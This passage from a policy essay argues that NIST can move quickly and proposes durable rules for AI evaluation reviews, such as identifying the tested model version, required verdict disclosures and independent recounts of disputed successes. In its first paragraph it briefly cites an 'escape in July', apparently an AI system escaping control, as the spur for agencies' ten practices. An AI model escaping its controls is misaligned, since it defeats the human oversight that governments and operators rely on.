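However, NIST can work faster when it has a reason to. After the escape in July, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their ten practices in about three months. By contrast, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May and published the findings only on 2 November, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Drafts can also be useful before they are final, as AI 800-2 has been to Canada and the international network.

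The objection is strongest for tasks, token budgets and numerical thresholds, which a single new model can make obsolete. Those belong in an annex that the agencies can revise every few months, or in a programme like AITE that keeps adding tests. The objection is much weaker for the other gaps in Heron's review. A rule for identifying the tested version, a list of what a verdict must disclose, and a right to have a second team recount disputed successes would not need rewriting for each better model. NIST could draft all three with what it already knows, and the agencies running the voluntary reviews could adopt them without waiting for an international committee.
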